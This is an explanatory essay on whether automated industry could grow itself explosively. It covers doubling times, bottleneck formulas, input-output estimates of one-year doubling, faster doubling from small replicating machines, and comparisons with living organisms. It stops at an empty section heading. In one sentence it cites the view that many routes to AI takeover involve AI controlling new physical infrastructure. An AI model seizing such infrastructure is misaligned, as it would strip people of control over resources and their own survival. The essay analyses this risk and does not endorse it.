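# How fast automated industry, construction and military action could move, and whether people could respond

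## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapidly compounding growth in physical production, which would begin once automated industry could build more of itself without human labour. Industry still needs that labour today. A car plant makes cars, other firms make its presses and robots, and people design, install, repair and supervise all of it, so a country that wants to double its output needs more workers or more productive ones. If machines did that work too, factories could use their output to build more factories and the machines to run them, and each round of building would make the next one larger. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the research group Forethought, is the source of the name, but the idea is much older.

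The worry that goes with it is that people would lose their place in such an economy before they could do anything about it. That is a chain of four premises:

1. Machines can replace human labour in industry.
2. Industry can then expand itself.
3. The expansion outruns human response.
4. People lose out as a result.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the remote cognitive work that people do at a competitive cost, would not establish the first premise, because that definition leaves out physical work such as laying pipe. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical automation to come later than cognitive automation, partly because records of office work are plentiful while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Even if robots could do every job in a plant, growth might be slow because the plant needs many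 years to produce equipment worth as much as itself, or because one imported component is scarce. If growth were fast, governments might still have time to respond, for instance because they control building permits and grid connections. And even if industry expanded too fast for any parliament to respond, people might end up richer if they owned the new industry or could tax it.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are true. They should then give the whole chain only about a 41 percent chance. But the last premise could be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, robots could put people out of work in an economy that grows at 2 percent a year.

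### Doubling times

Doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. It equals ln 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate. A quantity growing 4.6 percent a year therefore doubles every 15 years. After ten years it is about 1.6 times its original size, while a quantity that doubles every year is 1,024 times its original size.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
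|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.05-fold | 150 years |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 10 years |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 10 months |
| 1 week | about 4.5 quadrillion-fold | 10 weeks |

Weekly doubling could only last for a short time, because nothing on Earth could double every week for a year. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold, which is ten to thirteen doublings.

What is doubling also matters, because a small sector can double several times before total output changes much. The most recent doubling in the number of robots in the world took six years, by one count, and the world economy did not double in that time.

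### Work that divides and work that must wait

An automated workforce could be enormous, but its size would speed up some work far more than other work. A thousand workers can dig a long trench in close to a thousandth of the time one worker needs, because each can dig a separate section. But they still have to wait for the trench to be ready before pouring the foundation, and for the concrete to harden before putting weight on it. A thousand-hour wear test on a machine still takes a thousand hours. The longest sequence of steps that must be done in order sets a minimum for the construction lag, which is the time between committing resources to a factory or machine and its first output. A million extra robots could therefore build many factories at once without finishing any one of them much sooner.

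The doubling time depends on how much equipment each plant makes as well as on the lag. Suppose a plant takes a year to build, and an existing plant makes enough equipment in that year for three new ones. The stock of plants then grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months. If a plant's yearly output equips only a tenth of a new plant, the stock grows by 10 percent a year and takes about seven years to double, even if builders could put up the shell overnight.

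For a job whose steps follow one another there is a simple bottleneck formula. If a share *s* of the work goes *k* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Suppose a factory takes 24 months from decision to first output. Automation makes 18 of those months (design, ordering and assembly) ten times faster but does not shorten the 6 months of curing and testing. Then *s* is 0.75 and *k* is 10, so the job takes 7.8 months, about 3.1 times faster than before. With infinitely fast automation it would still take 6 months. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law, and economists call the task that stays slow a weak link.

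Much of the disagreement about speed is about *s*. People who expect slow growth find weak links everywhere, while those who expect fast growth answer that the slow steps can be changed, since an engineer in a hurry can choose bolted steel over concrete or ship modules that have already passed their tests. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts the general point about weak links in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) but still predicts very fast growth. He writes that even a spectacular gain in one part of a complex system usually does little for the whole. Manufacturing makes up less than 10 percent of American output, so by the formula even infinitely fast manufacturing would raise the total by only about 11 percent. He thinks human labour is different because it goes into everything, with wages taking about two-thirds of income in rich countries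 and much of the remaining third paying for labour indirectly.

### What it would mean to lose out

Displacement can mean at least three kinds of loss. People may lose their jobs or earn too little to cover their living costs. They may lose political influence, because governments and firms no longer need their work or because decisions are made faster than a committee can meet. At the extreme, they may lose control over land, resources and their own survival. Evidence that people will suffer one of these losses is often not evidence that they will suffer another.

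Hanson forecasts that people will lose most jobs and some of their influence but survive. If machines eventually become able to do every human task, most people will no longer be able to live on what they earn. But the owners of real estate and of businesses that build or supply machines would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and a small part of that wealth could keep humanity in comfort. He also expects fast machine decisions to leave slower human committees and regulators with little influence, and he thinks robots that are well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone. That comfort depends on owners keeping what they own while machines do the work and make many of the decisions. Davidson and Hadshar are less reassuring on this point. They write that many of the ways AI could take over involve its control of new physical infrastructure.

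The losses can also come in a different order. In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI systems direct human workers through phones and headsets, and large numbers of people move into manual work because their thinking is no longer worth paying for. Wages for that work might rise, and employment would stay high even though people no longer planned or directed production.

### Where the idea came from

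The mathematician John von Neumann worked out two parts of the idea separately. In a 1937 paper, he described an economy as a list of processes, each turning one bundle of goods into another a period later, and asked how fast all the goods could grow together if the whole surplus were reinvested in production. That maximum is now called the von Neumann growth rate. Workers enter the model only through the food and other necessities they consume, and their supply is unlimited. These assumptions fit any real economy poorly, but they would fit a fully automated one much better.

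After his work on early computers, von Neumann designed a machine that could copy itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes the design. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape to pick out and join the parts of a second machine. It then copies the tape into the second machine and switches it on. Because the tape is copied, it doesn't have to describe itself. This answers an old objection that a self-copying machine must contain a description of itself, which must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann later gave a rigorous version on a grid of cells. Both versions tell us little about industry, because the machine doesn't have to make its parts. The NASA report notes that a robot would reproduce very easily if it only had to insert a fuse into another robot.

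Their own study, from the summer of 1980, took up the harder case of a factory that starts from lunar soil. Freitas and Merkle (2004) recount its origins in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A NASA workshop in 1979 had estimated that a 100-ton plant on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, but fewer than 20 if it first multiplied itself. The leaders of the 1980 study preferred to avoid the subject because it was so controversial, but Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, insisted on it, and four participants broke away to form their own team.

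NASA's team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that could produce its own mass in a year. The team gave most thought to closure, its term for whether a factory can make everything it is made of. Earlier work on space manufacturing plants that did not copy themselves had put achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent, with Earth supplying the rest, including microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. At that level of closure, a seed that multiplied a thousandfold, to 100,000 tons, would need 4,000 to 10,000 tons of imported parts. Earth's industry as a whole achieves closure with people running it, but the team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

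The study projects output of about a million tons a year after 10 working years and more than 4 billion after 18 (3.7 billion in its table). The table allows two calendar years for each working year. These projections rest on what the team called "fast-exponential" growth, in which every existing unit helps to build the next one and *N* units finish it in 1/*N* of a year. The stock then grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling. If each unit builds its own copy, annual output is 51,200 tons after 10 working years and 13 million after 18. The faster case assumes that all construction work can be divided among more units, as trench digging can. A thousand units would have to complete a 100-ton factory in about nine hours.

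NASA's next leadership did not fund the plan, and the idea's next prominent advocate was an economist. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found a few long periods of steady growth, each over a hundred times faster than the one before. In the version he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years under industry once that mode is fully established. Output was actually doubling closer to every 15 years, which he attributes to a transition still under way. If the next jump resembles the earlier ones, output would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

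That answer is very precise for one based on two or three past jumps, and it depends on the choice of curve. A simple sum of exponentials fits the same data almost as well and gives anything from about 18 days to 4 years. Hanson also tested both versions using only data up to 1900. Actual growth over the twentieth century was 37-fold. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the transition to industry too late. In his 2008 article, the next economy doubles in a week to a month, after a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times. Applying those factors to a 15-year doubling time gives three weeks to three months, so the range of a week to a month fits the 6.3-year figure better. In the abstract of another version, Hanson claims only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

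Others read the same history as one gradual acceleration. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the researcher Paul Christiano lists how many years each doubling of output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20 and more than 20. He expects the doubling times to start shortening again. A reader of the post objected that growth rates had fallen through three doublings of the economy since 1965, which seemed to have no precedent, and that the fastest growth may therefore already be in the past. In *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economist Nordhaus (2015) built a model in which computing could set off such an acceleration, tested whether one was close, and concluded that it was not. His data predate today's AI systems, but his result depends on how far information can substitute for conventional inputs, which is still an open question.

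Hanson's blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* offers a mechanism for a jump in growth, which curves alone do not explain. Factories can already double capital (the machines, buildings and infrastructure used to produce other things) in weeks or months, but new machines are of little use without new workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. If machines could replace nearly all workers, he argues, the economy might double every month or so.

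In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, a researcher who then worked with the funder Open Philanthropy, started his argument with the car industry, which makes over 60 million vehicles a year. He thought it could switch to making robots, much as American factories switched to making arms in the Second World War, and that people would do physical work for AI systems until there were enough robots to replace them. He also distinguished the time a robot needs to earn back its price from the time a whole industrial system needs to double in size. The second is longer, because a system that doubles in a year must pay for its new factories out of one year's output instead of ten years' output.

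Forecasts of what would follow fall into three main groups. In the first, automated industry initially doubles about once a year, roughly the time existing factories would take to produce equipment worth as much as themselves. In the second, doubling times fall to weeks or days as machines improve and approach the speed at which insects and other small organisms multiply. In the third, change is gradual and takes decades, because firms and institutions adopt new technology slowly and some tasks stay hard to automate.

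## The case for yearly doubling once machines build machines

The textbook formula for national output gives a rough measure of Hanson's point that new machines are of little use without new workers. If capital earns a third of all income, doubling every machine and building while the workforce stays fixed raises output by only about 26 percent. But the cost of replacing worn-out capital doubles. As building continues, replacement costs keep growing faster than output, and eventually all investment goes into replacement.

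Rich economies have kept growing because new technology makes each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what growth theory predicts if machines can take the workers' place. In one of their simplest models, capital grows at the rate

*sA* − *d*,

where *A* is the amount of new capital that one unit of capital makes in a year, *s* is the share of output that goes back into production, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. The rate does not fall as capital accumulates, because each new plant comes with new robots to run it. Suppose existing equipment makes 80 percent of its own value in new equipment each year, all of that goes back into production, and 10 percent of the stock wears out. The stock then grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in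 about a year.

Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that American industry could already reproduce itself in about a year if it did not need people. Today, he points out, people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If factories could make workers as they make cars, it would make sense to reinvest far more. The case for yearly doubling therefore depends mostly on measurements of existing industry and requires no inventions beyond those needed to replace workers.

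### A first gain from human workers

Davidson and Hadshar expect a large rise in output while AI systems are still directing people, before robots do most of the work. They multiply three gains. Bringing average workers up to the level of the best would roughly double output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Running every firm as well as the top firms would triple output. Moving office workers into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which they round to about 10, and they write in their summary that this could happen within a few years. A tenfold rise over five years would mean doubling every 18 months.

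That figure is probably too high. The best firms do well partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. Top firms also have better equipment, which good instructions cannot supply, although Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using a smaller gap between firms. And by the textbook formula, doubling the number of workers with the same machines raises output by only about 59 percent. The gain also comes only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

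### Factories and robots that pay for themselves

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of the initial doubling time for the next stage, when robots do the physical work. They assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour to control it.

Their preferred estimate compares what factories are worth with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials and services bought from other firms. (The note has "bn" after both numbers, but that must be a slip for trillions, because yearly US output is about $29 trillion. The ratio is the same either way.) At that rate, factories take about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6) to produce value added equal to the value of their capital.

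This simple division leaves out compounding and wear. If each new factory starts producing as soon as it is ready, the growth rate is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the doubling time is about 17 months. If a tenth of the capital also wears out each year, the doubling time rises to about 22 months.

Davidson and Hadshar also adjust for the cost of labour, because value added includes wages and can all be turned into new capital only if labour is free. They put labour at very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for the cost of robots. They note that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but consider this a small problem because builders in a hurry have finished large ones sooner. They think superhuman AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and conclude that doubling would take roughly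 a year or less. The statistics alone support a doubling time closer to two years. Getting it down to one depends on how much better AI could run a factory, which nobody has measured.

Their other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matches a very productive person and works day and night might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, and gets a payback time of six weeks.

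Neither figure is a doubling time, because the new factories must be paid for as well, as Shulman pointed out. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that owners normally spread a factory's cost over ten years, so a one-year doubling time would multiply the amount each robot's price includes for the factory by ten. A two-year doubling time would multiply it by five, but a robot earns almost five times as much in two years as in five months (Davidson and Hadshar say six). Since the factory is only one part of the robot's cost, the larger charge seems affordable.

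Building faster also costs more. Factories now take one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require building them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year or less because AI labour would make design and management cheaper. They give this method less weight than the other.

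They put the initial doubling time on the order of a year in the main text of the note, but on the order of "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of the appendix. They cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, which have each doubled about every two years. But the makers of those products could buy steel, machine tools and electricity from a much larger economy that was hardly growing. If everything has to double, the steelworks and power stations must double too.

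### Adding up the whole supply chain

Binder counts those suppliers in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He starts with the American input-output table for 2017, which divides the economy into about 400 industries and gives the dollar value of steel, electricity and every other good that each industry uses up per dollar of output. He adds official figures for the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and for how quickly they wear out. He then sets household consumption to zero and ignores foreign trade, so all output left after materials and replacements becomes new capital.

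In symbols, let *x* be the list of how much each industry produces in a year. Then

*x* = *Mx* + *Dx* + *gCx*.

Here *Mx* is the goods that industries use up as materials, *Dx* is the replacements for worn-out capital, and *Cx* is the stock of capital needed to produce *x*. To grow at a rate *g*, the economy must add new capital equal to *g* times that stock each year. Only one mix of industries in which every industry produces something satisfies the equation, and its *g* is the von Neumann growth rate. An economy with any other mix will run short of some goods and have too much of others.

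Suppose an economy has 1,000 identical machines, divided between a workshop and a steelworks. In a year, a machine in the workshop can make two new machines, each from a ton of steel, and a machine in the steelworks can make one and a third tons of steel. With 400 machines in the workshop and 600 in the steelworks, the economy makes 800 tons of steel and turns it into 800 machines. If 100 old machines wear out, the stock grows by 700, a rate of 0.7 a year. Any other division is slower. For example, with 700 machines in the workshop and 300 in the steelworks, there is only enough steel for 400 new machines, and the net gain is 300.

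Suppose every machine also needs a robot operator that lasts as long as the machine but takes a tenth as much steel and workshop time to make. The economy can then make about 727 machines with operators instead of 800 machines without them, and the growth rate falls to 0.63. If each robot takes ten times that much steel and workshop time, a machine with its operator takes twice as much as a machine alone, and growth falls to 0.3. This tenfold increase cuts growth by only about half because robots were a small part of the total to begin with.

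Binder's model does the same thing with 398 industries and then adds two more, one making robots and the other selling computing. His central case has $30,000 robot bodies, with AI systems in data centres controlling them and doing the office work. The doubling times, in years, depend on how many hours a week plants run:

| How plants run | Labour is free | Central robot and computing costs | Ten times those costs |
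|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week without stopping | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows. He most often uses the central figure in the third row, a growth rate of 0.79 a year, which means doubling in about 10.5 months. Construction lags and costlier mining reduce it to 0.59, or doubling in about 14 months. Tables for other advanced economies give similar results, so the estimate is not due to a quirk in American statistics.

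By Binder's own table, a tenfold rise in robot and computing costs would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthen the doubling time from 10.5 months to 18. Binder writes that such a rise would not affect growth significantly, but this is a large difference, even though growth would still be far faster than any in the historical record. A tenfold rise may also be too small a test for computing. Binder's central figure comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain, and the plausible range around that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. If the central figure is near the middle of the range, the top is about a hundred times higher. Binder replies that the brain is a loose upper bound, since specialised AI already does many tasks with less computing.

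An economy growing this fast devotes much more of its output to construction and machinery than today's does. Construction rises from 4.7 percent of output to 19.5 percent, and machinery from 1.1 percent to 17.1 percent. Robots and data centres together account for only about 2 percent, so a six-week payback on a robot is compatible with a doubling time of almost a year. Most of the effort goes into buildings, machine tools and metal. Today's economy would need time to change over. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that total output would take about five years to double once if investors put 13 percent of GDP into automated industry.

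Dollar figures for broad industries can also obscure bottlenecks. "Machinery" covers thousands of products, and a shortage of one special machine that few firms know how to make could delay production of many others without showing in the table. Binder's equation includes only the average machine in each category and assumes that doubling every input doubles output.

### How much people would consume

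The 0.79 figure is a maximum because it leaves no output for households. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Goods and services for households would grow just as fast, so living standards could rise quickly even in an economy devoted mainly to building machines.

Nobody knows what share the owners would choose to reinvest. Economists often treat this as a choice between consuming now and consuming more later. A high return on investment encourages waiting, while impatience and the falling value of extra goods discourage it. When Binder applies such a rule to his figure of 0.59, growth falls to 0.32 a year and the doubling time rises to 2.2 years. He adds that a high risk of war or catastrophe might reduce saving further, since people have less reason to wait for a future they may not see.

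He also argues that competition would raise reinvestment. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests only half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years. A government that fears its neighbour might not accept falling that far behind. The argument is weaker where one country is far ahead of the rest, or where rivals can verify an agreement to hold back.

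### Production methods for cheap labour

In the calculation so far, robots simply take over the jobs people did in 2017. Binder considers the methods used in those jobs a poor fit for a robot economy, because firms designed them around human workers and wages. He has therefore repeated the calculation with other methods, using only current or past technology. His central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling in four to eight months.

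His most secure change is to remove everything that serves only people, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. That change alone makes the economy grow at a rate of 0.88 a year, doubling in about nine and a half months, if permits cause no delay and builders match the fastest construction times on record.

AI might also bring ordinary plants closer to the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant more productive than 90 percent of its competitors produces roughly 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, since the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement errors.

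Equipment could also be less durable. As an illustration that ignores physical limits, which the economy would reach long before then, doubling every year would make it about a billion times larger in 30 years. A machine built to last that long would do most of its work when it was a negligible part of the capital stock, so it would be better to build something cheaper that wears out sooner. Plants could also use more labour and less machinery, because replacing a worker with robots and computing would cost about 8 percent of the worker's wage. With all these changes, Binder gets a growth rate of 1.28 a year and a doubling time of about six and a half months.

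Old methods help for the same reason. A steel mill in 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but tied up less machinery per ton of steel. Over the next 70 years, American firms replaced workers with equipment, which raised output per worker but more than halved the rate at which the economy could have reproduced itself with free labour. When Binder lets each industry use the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017, and adds most of the other changes, the growth rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year, a doubling time of four and a half to five months.

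The eight-month estimate has better support than the four-month one. Binder found only 97 of the 398 industries similar enough to compare across the decades, and some of those comparisons use inflation-adjusted sales instead of tons or kilowatt-hours. He bases his estimate of how far firms would shift from machinery to labour on their responses to small changes in wages, but has to apply it to a fall in wages of more than 90 percent. He warns against taking those particular numbers too seriously.

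### How growth would speed up

The estimates so far keep technology fixed, which gives a constant growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar also ask what happens as robots get cheaper to make. If the same factories can make twice as many robots, the growth rate doubles.

How soon that happens depends on the experience curve, the regular fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production. In figures Davidson and Hadshar collected from many industries, costs halved after 1 to 10 doublings of production in chemicals, 1 to 2.5 in computer hardware, and about 3 in the economy as a whole. Computer chips took only 0.2 doublings, which they regard as a famous exception. Their only figure for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide the raw data. They conclude that robot numbers would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

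Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the last three take nine months. Nine doublings, which make the stock 512 times larger, take 5.25 years. The total is sensitive to the experience curve:

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for nine doublings |
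|---|---|
| No acceleration | 9 years |
| 5 | 7 years |
| 3 | 5.25 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

If the rule with three doublings held forever, output would become infinite within six years, so it must break down at some point.

The argument has a weakness well before that. Experience curves describe the cost of one product, but the whole system speeds up only if factories, machine tools and power supplies also become cheaper. Cheaper robots alone would do little. In Binder's model, even free robots and free computing raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of capital with a slow experience curve and no good substitute could hold back everything else. Their figure for the whole economy also uses cumulative research spending as the measure of experience, so to apply it to robots they have to assume that robot research grows as fast as the number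 of robots.

### Automating production and automating research

Some forecasts of rapid growth start with AI that does research instead of robots that build factories. Trammell and Korinek find that the two have very different effects. If machines can do the work of production, growth becomes much faster even if *A*, the number of machines one machine can build in a year, never rises. If *A* also rises, growth keeps accelerating. In their example, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

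If AI automates research but production still needs people, the result is less certain. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can pay for more automated research, but ideas also tend to become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek compare how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress with how quickly progress becomes harder as technology advances. If the ratio of the first to the second is above one, automated research can drive ever-faster growth, while if it is below one, each round of improvement leads to a smaller round.

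For the economy as a whole, they cite an estimate of about one third for this ratio. At that value, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of the population growth rate. With a population growing 1 percent a year, technology would improve by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent. The ratio looks much higher in some fields, about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for software, so research there might accelerate by itself. Even then, researchers may need information that comes only from running real factories and businesses, and that information would grow no faster than the economy.

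A temporary surge is more plausible. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock's total computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The surge might end fairly soon if it stayed within research, but it could also produce the robots that automate production. Automated research would then determine when yearly doubling began, but the speed of growth would depend on the factories.

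Scarce natural resources could also slow growth later. In one model, machines can do all the work, and land and other fixed resources earn 5 percent of income. Growth eventually settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by about 20 percent a year and doubles every three and a half years. That would still be very fast, but much slower than Binder's figures for an economy that has not yet reached such limits.

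### Whether it will happen, and when

All these growth rates assume that machines can do the work. An input-output table records what firms bought from one another in a year when people ran the factories, so it cannot show when, or whether, robots will be able to repair a furnace or wire a substation. Binder accepts this. He describes the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, and says this prediction may be right. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and a reader who reposted the interview commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

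Trammell and Korinek go a little further but give no probabilities. They argue that if machines that can do all work are possible at any cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. But that could take a very long time if the machines are expensive and wages rise slowly.

Automation may also not reach every task. Jones and Tonetti find that weak links limit output even when machines improve quickly at the tasks they already do. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

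Even if Binder is right about physical output, official growth figures might look different. He does not convert his results into GDP, because machine-made goods would become so cheap that today's prices would poorly reflect their value. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses world output as statistical agencies measure it, and calls growth explosive when output rises more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a year. It concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

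Some evidence for Binder's central assumption might appear before factories begin to multiply. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows indicators including how easily capital can replace labour and whether capital's share of income is rising. A sustained change in several of them would make the assumption more plausible, but the researchers caution that it would not prove explosive growth was coming.

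## The case for doubling in weeks or days

Doubling every four and a half months is close to the fastest growth Binder gets from methods that American firms have already used. He doesn't expect an automated economy to stick to those methods for long. He writes that the economy would have to double only a few times before it had far more AI minds than human ones, and he expects their inventions to transform production further.

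People who forecast doubling in weeks or days think today's factories are a poor guide to that later stage. Even without the offices and drivers' cabs that Binder removes, a factory still has machines large enough for a person to load and repair. It also has hand tools with grips and triggers, which a robot wouldn't need if the tool were attached directly to its arm. No law of physics requires any of these features, and some living things copy themselves in days or hours. On this view, a year is only how long one kind of factory takes to reproduce itself, and an enormous AI workforce would have good reason to look for a faster kind.

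### Why smaller machines work faster

A robot arm that moves its hand at half a metre per second takes two seconds to carry a part one metre. An arm a fifth as long, moving at the same speed, has to carry its part only a fifth as far, which takes 0.4 seconds. The small arm has to start and stop five times as sharply, but it and its load weigh 125 times less, so the force on it is 25 times smaller. Its cross-section is also 25 times smaller, so it bends by the same fraction of its length as the large arm. A machine shop built at this scale could therefore make its own weight in products in about a fifth of the time. Freitas and Merkle apply the same reasoning to assembly, and think the time it takes may be roughly proportional to the size of the assembler.

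Small objects also have more surface for their weight. A solid cube one metre across has 6 square metres of surface, while the same material cut into millimetre cubes has 6,000. Materials enter and heat leaves through the surface, so Davidson and Hadshar expect small machines to take in more material per kilogram of their own mass.

The engineer Carl Feynman, in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), turned the first of these effects into an estimate. He describes a metal shed about a metre across, full of robot arms and machine tools at a fifth of their usual size, controlled by AI in a data centre. He estimates from the prices of ordinary machine tools that one machinist would need about a year to make everything in a machine shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. Shrinking the shop divides that year by five, and working without sleep or rest divides it by four.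 He then doubles the result because the robots would be clumsier than a person. That leaves a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, for the machine to copy itself. In a reply to Binder's work on production methods, Feynman said that shrinking the machinery gave his largest single gain.

Some processes don't speed up this way. Electric motors have to be larger relative to the rest of a machine as the machine shrinks. Ovens and furnaces work less well when small, because a small mass of molten steel has more surface for its volume and loses its heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch of steel is about a cubic metre, enough for 100 of his machines, and that one mill making five batches a day could supply 15,000 of them. The mill would therefore be a large plant, and builders would have to add mills fast enough to double the steel supply every five weeks. Power stations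 would also be large, and their capacity would have to double at the same rate.

Electronics are a bigger difficulty. Each new machine needs a package of about a kilogram from outside, containing its electronics and most of its other non-steel parts. Feynman imagines a billion machines after three years, which would take a billion packages, half of them in the last five weeks. So his estimate covers cutting and assembling steel, while the chip industry would have to keep pace by some other means. One reader objected that most of the effort of making a machine goes into these outside parts, since steel is cheap because it is easy to work. This is the closure problem that NASA's team met in 1980.

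Small machines make small products. Feynman's answer is that each machine can build a slightly larger one, so the best plan is to multiply the machines at the smallest scale and build larger ones only at the end. Freitas and Merkle describe a related principle, convergent assembly, in which machines join small parts into larger ones, then join those, until the product is metres across.

Evidence from other designs suggests a smaller gain from shrinking. Freitas and Merkle find that replication time rises with roughly the fourth root of mass. By that rule, a machine a fifth as long, and so 125 times lighter, would copy itself 3.3 times as fast rather than five times. NASA's 100-ton factory would copy itself in a year. To cut that to a week, designers would have to reduce its mass about seven-million-fold, to around 14 grams.

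The rule is loose. The designs that Freitas and Merkle place near their line include a 443-ton system that would take 54 years to copy itself and a 20-kilogram machine that would take about four and a half months, and both exist only on paper. They conclude that replicators a metre or more across would probably need months or years unless they used molecular-scale manufacturing. Feynman's 50-kilogram machine would be faster, so either he has found a better approach or he has left something out. He acknowledges that he may have forgotten some very productive machine that machine-tool makers use.

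### What living things prove

*What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the fastest doubling time of a bacterial cell at about 500 seconds, based on theory and measurement. Bacteria in extreme environments take almost 100 million times as long, on the order of a thousand years. A replicator's doubling time can therefore depend as much on its surroundings as on its own machinery.

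Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains rather than bacteria, which may be too simple to go on to build complicated machines. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, the population would double about once a day. Fruit flies are weak and have very limited minds, so Davidson and Hadshar offer rats as a more cautious comparison. In good conditions a rat population doubles in about six weeks. They conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, and treat this as an upper bound on speed.

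Flies and rats show that a system with senses, muscles and some capacity for learning can copy itself in days or weeks, at ordinary temperatures and mostly from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Evolution never selected for the fastest possible doubling in an animal with a brain, so a designed machine might double faster than they do.

The fast growth of some organisms doesn't show that an industrial economy could double as quickly. A fly larva eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, while a steelworks has to start from ore. Algae are a fairer comparison, since they live on sunlight, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals, and the fastest kinds double every couple of hours. But in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder notes that algae can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances,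 and he concludes that nothing like them could power a real economy.

Another gap in the case is how to control the replicators. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a computer chip will run any program written in its code, but no such code exists for a fruit fly's brain. They suggest that artificial replicators might multiply by instinct until certain conditions made them switch to building more complex machines, or might take instructions from AI systems. Either way, the building would come after the multiplying, and the doubling time doesn't include it, so a swarm that grew a billion-fold in a month might still take a year to build its first chip factory.

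Designing such a thing may also be extremely hard. *How Much for One Protein?*, a post on the blog Do the Math, argues that even the simplest life is far more complex than anything people can create, and that human devices can't copy, heal or feed themselves. That is a fair description of present engineering, and it counts against treating the fruit fly as nearly a blueprint. It is weaker evidence about what a much larger and more capable workforce could design.

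### How far learning by doing could go

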